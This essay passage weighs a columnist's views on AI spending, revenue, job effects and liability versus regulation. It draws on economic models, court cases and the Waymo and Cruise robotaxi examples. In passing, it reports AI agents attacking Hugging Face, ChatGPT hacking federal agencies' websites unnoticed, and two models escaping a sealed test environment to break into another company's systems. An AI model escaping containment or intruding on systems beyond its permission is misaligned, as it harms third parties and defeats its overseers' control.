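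Kessler then compared that sum with OpenAI's sales. The company expected $3.7 billion in 2024, $12 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2029. The 2025 forecast was slightly low, as press reports put the actual total at about $13 billion. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a Reuters report that put OpenAI's annualised revenue above $20 billion in 2025, but that figure is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which overstates the year's total for a growing company. Revenue would have to grow by about 67 percent a year from the 2025 total to reach $100 billion in 2029.

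Spending also beat the forecasts. Kessler quoted a forecast that Nvidia would take in $177 billion in 2025, and it took in more than $200 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026. By Cahn's method, AI revenue of more than $800 billion would be needed to justify that spending. OpenAI had committed $1.4 trillion to future computing capacity by late 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives' *The AI Bubble's Shaky Math* (2025). That is over a hundred times its revenue that year. OpenAI did better than Kessler's column might have led a reader to expect, but the gap between spending and revenue that worried him still grew.

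Later estimates of the revenue needed are higher than Cahn's. Tangermann reports that an analyst at the research firm Gartner put the figure at close to $2 trillion a year by 2029. Baker (2026), in *On the Money*, thought that OpenAI and Anthropic together needed at least $1 trillion a year to break even, and probably $1.5 trillion. He added that the industry's revenue growth had slowed sharply since the second quarter of 2026.

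### Five percent of the work

Kessler also cited Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate who thought that AI could perform only 5 percent of jobs and that "a lot of money is going to get wasted". The 5 percent comes from a model of tasks, and few jobs consist of a single task. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated the productivity gain over ten years by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on each:

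productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

He used estimates that AI could help with about 20 percent of tasks and that using it would be profitable within a decade for 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Experiments suggested that AI saves about 27 percent of labour costs, which he converted to 14.4 percent of total costs because AI does not save on equipment and other inputs. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a gain of 0.66 percent over the whole decade. Extra investment would make the rise in GDP somewhat larger, and Outside the Beltway's *A bullish view of AI that's not so bullish* puts his estimate of that rise at no more than 1 to 2 percent in total.

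The multiplication is correct, but the inputs date from a time when AI was much weaker. If using AI became profitable for all the exposed tasks and saved 30 percent of their cost, the gain would be about 6 percent, nine times the original estimate. The rise in the Remote Labor Index suggests that the share of tasks needs revising upwards. The formula also leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, where many optimists expect the largest gains.

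Acemoglu's low estimate of what AI can do fits poorly with Kessler's optimism. An extra 1 or 2 percent of GDP in ten years would hardly "transform our lives for the better", as Kessler's column promised. If Acemoglu is right, much of the money is lost, with no large gain to make up for it. Kessler could consistently accept that companies are overspending and reject the low estimate, but he quoted both in the same paragraph.

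### Wasted money, useful machines

The case for expecting both waste and gain from the AI boom rests on the dot-com boom, when Kessler was a fund manager. MishTalk's commentary on his column recalled Gemstar, whose on-screen programme guides were expected to make it the gateway to interactive television. Its shares fell from $107.43 in March 2000 to $2.36 in September 2002, and the advertising revenue its investors had expected eventually went to Google. Advisor Perspectives points out that the public kept the fibre-optic cable laid during the boom, which still works.

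The AI boom may leave less behind than the fibre boom did. Buildings and power lines last for decades, but an AI chip is usually out of date within a few years, so a company that buys a bankrupt rival's data centre in 2030 may have to replace the chips. The knowledge of how to build good models lasts longer than the chips and is probably a better comparison with fibre.

By the autumn of 2026, investors were taking losses. Mackintosh (2026), in *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?*, compared falls from that year's highs with those of 2000. Nvidia had fallen 48 percent, against 62 percent in 2000; Oracle 60 percent, against 37 percent; and the S&P 500 12 percent, against almost 15 percent. He noted that one big difference so far was that the dot-com bust led to a recession.

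A crash in AI shares would not contradict Kessler's view, since he expected investors to waste money. Defaults on AI companies' loans would be harder to reconcile with it, because the damage can spread beyond shareholders to lenders and to firms that have nothing to do with AI. The Bank of England warned in November that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year.

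Kessler built his career on the idea that cheaper computing leads people to spend more on it, so he ought to accept a test based on prices. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported that the effective price businesses pay for AI tokens had fallen 41 percent between March and September. Customers would have to use 69 percent more tokens to keep total spending level. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, thought the falling prices raised questions about the strength of the boom.

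But Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the cost of renting the chips rose that year while token prices fell. Rising rents suggest that people still want more computing than they can get, as Kessler would predict. They also squeeze profit margins at any AI company that rents its chips and sells tokens, so its investors may get nothing even though its customers get low prices, much as in 2000.

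Kessler's reason for expecting a long-run gain would be in doubt if token use stopped growing fast enough to make up for lower prices, or if businesses used AI heavily for years without producing more per worker. The effect on jobs will be clearer from the later careers of people who were 22 to 25 when hiring slowed. If they still earn less in their thirties than similar people in fields less exposed to AI, cheaper services will have been poor compensation for them.

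## Lawsuits instead of pauses, licences and regulation

Kessler accepts that the AI boom will waste money and eliminate jobs, but he does not conclude that governments should hold it back. The line under the headline of his September 2026 column reads, "Liability is much more effective than regulation at pushing companies to be safe." Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, and lawsuits enforce it afterwards. It leaves companies free to train and release what they like, whereas a pause would stop training, and licensing would require companies to get permission first.

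Any columns Kessler wrote in 2023 about the pause letter or Altman's licensing proposal are behind the Journal's paywall, and no public page appears to quote them. The Benton Institute, which follows communications policy, lists an early 2024 column headlined "A global government to monitor AI? That sounds great to those obsessed with control." Editors often write headlines, so this one shows that he opposed the idea but doesn't give his reasons.

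### From eyes-off driving to "Who's liable?"

In "The Real AI Fear: Lawyers", Kessler calls OpenAI and Anthropic the Mercedes and BMW of AI because they "share a growing fear of liability". He then explains the levels of automated driving. In a Level 2 car, the software steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road. In a Level 3 car, the driver can read a book but must be ready to take over. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4, which means they need no driver but work only in certain places and weather.

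Kessler writes that BMW and Mercedes received approval for Level 3 driving in Germany in 2024, then paused it in 2026 and returned to Level 2. The companies cited costs, but Kessler is "convinced the real reason is liability." He reasons that a court would probably blame the driver for a Level 2 crash and the carmaker for a Level 3 crash, so he wants readers to ask "Who's liable?" whenever they hear a warning about AI.

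Kessler's reading of the carmakers' motives is doubtful. Mercedes had sold a Level 3 system in Germany since 2022 and had said it would take responsibility for crashes the system caused, so it already risked lawsuits before 2026. The system was an expensive option that worked only on motorways, and poor sales could explain the pause. German law also makes a car's registered keeper liable even without fault. The keeper's insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Still, the damages a carmaker expects to pay are one of its costs, so the companies' explanation and Kessler's could both be partly true.

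If he is right, the carmakers protected themselves by giving responsibility back to the driver, which does not necessarily make anyone safer. People who have to supervise a car that steers itself tend to stop paying attention. An AI company could shift responsibility in the same way by having users approve every step an agent takes, knowing that most will just click "yes".

*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling that Google was liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly.

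AI companies have some reason to fear lawsuits. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. But the authors who sued could threaten such a large claim because Congress had set damages for each copied work, which owners can collect without proving a loss. Victims of other harms have no such provision. Sharma (2025) wrote in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* that plaintiffs had had little success against technology companies, and proposed licensing AI engineers instead, much as states license doctors.

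### Whether AI companies already owe a fiduciary duty

In August 2026 Kessler suggested that AI companies are "covered by common-law fiduciary responsibility", the duty of loyalty and care that a lawyer owes a client. Judges develop the common law case by case, so if Kessler is right, courts could enforce this duty without waiting for Congress.

Some legal scholars partly agree with Kessler. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, agrees that courts can start now, without legislation. But he thinks the duty depends on how a company markets and designs a system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users rely on it, so a company doesn't owe it to every user. If a company sold a chatbot as a personal financial adviser, Marks's duty of loyalty would forbid the chatbot from steering users into funds that pay the company a commission. A user who asks a general chatbot to tidy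 a spreadsheet has probably not entrusted it with anything comparable.

Lange (2026) argues more broadly, in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, that fiduciary theory applies wherever people use an assistant over a long period, because the developer controls its behaviour, its memory and how it keeps users engaged. On his view, the developer owes users fiduciary duties whether or not they come to harm. That would improve on ordinary liability, which applies only after an injury.

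Others write as if AI companies do not yet have this duty. TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* quotes the law professor Nita Farahany: "Your doctor has a fiduciary duty to you. ChatGPT doesn't." Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) recommends a duty of loyalty for companies that offer AI agents to consumers, and notes that no rule currently requires them to disclose conflicts of interest. According to Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), the Australian scholar Adrian McCullagh argues that an AI system cannot be a fiduciary because it is not a legal person. His argument is compatible with Kessler's claim, which is about the companies.

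Kessler's claim is therefore a reasonable prediction about some products but too sweeping as a description of the law. It also barely applies to the dangers he tells readers to treat as noise. A fiduciary duty protects the person who placed trust in the company. Hugging Face was not relying on OpenAI's agents for advice when they attacked it, and most victims of an AI-designed virus would not have placed any such trust in the company whose AI designed it.

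### When liability is enough

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Two of the factors he considered generally favour liability. A company usually knows more than a regulator about the risks of its product and the cost of reducing them, so it makes sense to let the company choose its own precautions and make it pay for any harm that results. Liability is also cheaper to administer, because courts deal only with the accidents that happen, while inspectors have to check everybody. The economist Roland Fryer applied the first point to AI in the Journal, writing that regulators often cannot observe a developer's true costs or daily behaviour.

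Shavell also explained that liability deters too little when a company can cause more harm than it can pay for. The same is true when a company has a good chance of escaping a lawsuit, perhaps because victims cannot tell who hurt them or each has lost too little to bother suing. AI agents could make the culprit especially hard to find. According to Baker, OpenAI did not know that ChatGPT had hacked into two federal agencies' websites.

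The limit on what a company can pay matters most for catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $100 billion plans to train a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion in harm, and a $5 billion precaution would remove the risk. The expected harm is 1 percent of $2 trillion, or $20 billion, so the precaution is well worth taking. But a court cannot collect more than the company has, so the company's expected payout is only 1 percent of $100 billion, or $1 billion, and it does better by skipping the precaution.

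| | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the precaution | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| Take the precaution | $5 billion | $5 billion |

Liability gives the company enough reason to take the precaution only if:

chance of disaster × the smaller of (harm, company's assets) > cost of the precaution

With these numbers, the company would have to be worth more than $500 billion. Investors valued OpenAI at about that much in October 2025, but most of an AI company's value consists of expected future profits, and little of it would survive a $2 trillion disaster. Victims would therefore be able to collect much less than the company had been worth beforehand. Lawsuits might also add little deterrence in such a case, since a company that expects a disaster to ruin it already has a reason to be careful.

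Human extinction would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit, so the company responsible would expect to pay no damages, however rich it was. The same would be true if humans permanently lost control and courts lost their power too. Kessler's case for lawsuits is much stronger when AI gives bad medical advice or makes a mistaken payment, because the victim can usually identify the company and the company can afford the damages.

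Shavell concluded that society should generally use liability and regulation together. Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, said the same about AI in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*. The article answered the investors Joe Lonsdale and David Sacks and appeared ten days before Kessler's column. Marcus supports holding AI companies liable but sees no reason why that should rule out regulation. Commercial aviation has both, and he thinks flying would not be safe otherwise.

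### Ways to strengthen liability

Governments could require AI companies to carry insurance. In the example above, an insurer covering the full $2 trillion would charge a company at least $20 billion if it skipped the precaution and almost nothing if it took it. The company would then spend $5 billion on the precaution to save $20 billion in premiums. Such an insurer would be hard to find, because the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have roughly $700 billion of capital between them and also need it for hurricanes and earthquakes.

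Partial cover could still help. Just over $500 billion would be enough to justify this precaution, though insurers would be reluctant to commit so much to a single risk. American nuclear plants need a licence, and they must also carry private insurance and contribute to a shared fund. The insurance and the fund together provide around $16 billion for an accident, and the law caps the plants' liability at about that level. Compulsory insurance is a form of regulation, because somebody has to decide which models need it and how much is enough, and if a company cannot operate without cover, the insurer in effect decides whether to license it.

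In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes punitive damages, meaning payments beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system causes a limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The company would pay for the larger risk it took while it still has money and people are alive to sue it. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement in these cases.

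In the example, ordinary liability leaves $19 billion of expected harm uncompensated. If the same carelessness has a 50 percent chance of causing a near miss that ends in court, punitive damages should be about $19 billion divided by 0.5, or $38 billion, which the company could pay. If the chance of a near miss is only 5 percent, the figure rises to $380 billion and the company is bankrupt again. Weil's proposal therefore works best when near misses usually come before a disaster, and it does not work when there are none.

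OpenAI's July 2026 incident looks like the kind of case he has in mind. *Do You Know Who Pays If Your AI Agent Goes Rogue?* (Segram, 2026) describes how two of the company's models escaped a sealed testing environment and broke into another company's systems. Ordinary damages would cover the cleanup but not the harm a more capable model might have done. Under current law, American courts would probably not award enough to account for that larger risk. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the victim's compensation, so a $10 million loss would support an award of less than $100 million, not $38 billion.

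Courts could also adopt strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) supports this as a way to move the risk from society to the companies seeking the revenue. Victims would not have to prove what went wrong inside a model that even its developers do not fully understand. But the company would have no more money to pay damages, so the problem in the example would remain.

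Defenders of the common law object to writing new statutes for each technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the law must not chase technology, partly because of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency meant to supervise it. At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Hawley told Altman and Marcus that this usually happens to agencies, and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law had gaps. Hawley asked whether he really thought litigation would be slower than Congress. By 2026, according to Marcus, Hawley supported both liability and regulation.

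Baker thinks sensible regulation would be best, but he distrusts the officials who would currently run an AI regulator. He would use existing law, including criminal prosecution of executives. The threat of prison would deter a chief executive even when the company could not pay the damages, so prosecution is a better answer to Shavell's problem than a larger fine. But prosecutors, like plaintiffs, usually act after the harm, and nobody would be left to prosecute after human extinction.

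### What Waymo adds to the car example

Kessler uses the carmakers to show that liability makes companies careful. If he is right about their motives, their example also shows that liability can keep a useful product off the road, because a company pays for the crashes its cars cause but isn't paid for those they prevent. Fryer reports a similar effect in hiring, where companies he works with have abandoned algorithms that chose better candidates than people did, because the legal risk was not worth it.

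Waymo is more exposed to lawsuits than BMW or Mercedes because its cars have no driver to blame, yet it has kept expanding. By 2025 it was giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week, and its own analyses show far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Fear of lawsuits therefore does not fully explain the carmakers' retreat. One likely difference is that Waymo earns a fare on every ride, while a carmaker sells the system once and may be liable for it for as long as the car is on the road.

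Waymo also answers to regulators, and needs state permits to run driverless cars in California and to charge passengers. On 11 November 2026 the state barred its cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, so probably nobody had much of a legal claim. The regulator could still act on the near miss, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

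The earlier case of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, allows a rough comparison between paying a settlement and losing permits. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits about three weeks later, partly because the company had not been open about what happened. The pedestrian reportedly settled for between $8 million and $12 million, a tiny sum compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. The suspension stopped Cruise's driverless service in the state at once, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year.

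These cases, which come from the industry Kessler chose as his example, count against his general claim that liability is much more effective than regulation. They do not prove that licensing would work for AI models, because an inspector can see a car enter a closed road, but no comparable test shows that a new model is safe.

### Whether fear of lawsuits explains the warnings

The title of Kessler's column implies that what AI companies really fear is lawyers, not the extinction their leaders warn about. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues against the broader idea that these warnings serve the companies' interests. The motives he rejects are advertising, distraction from present harms, and a wish for rules that would shut out competitors. He does not discuss fear of liability, but much of his evidence bears on Kessler's suggestion too.

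In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in the technology industry, Amodei was discussing the danger that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped competing organisations could cooperate on safety. He also hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body. That is close to what he proposed in September 2026. Fear of lawsuits over Anthropic's products cannot explain why he wanted it four years before the company existed.

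People without AI companies to protect have given the same warnings. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half put the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power at 10 percent or more, though people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio for their work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 to start a nonprofit that warns about AI risk, and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Not all experts agree. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio, is not worried, but he runs an AI company.

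The warnings are also an odd response to a fear of lawyers, since a cautious lawyer would advise a chief executive not to say in public that his product might kill people. Future plaintiffs often have to show that the company could have foreseen the harm, and such a statement gives them evidence.

Even if fear of liability did not produce the warnings, it could still influence what the companies ask for. A company worried about lawsuits might welcome federal rules if Congress agreed to bar claims against companies that followed them. Hawley complained in September 2026 that AI executives were asking for an exemption from antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, and said Congress should make them liable instead. Such an exemption would let the companies agree to slow down, but would not protect them from lawsuits by people their products had injured. If they also asked for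 protection from those lawsuits, Kessler's suspicion would be much easier to believe.
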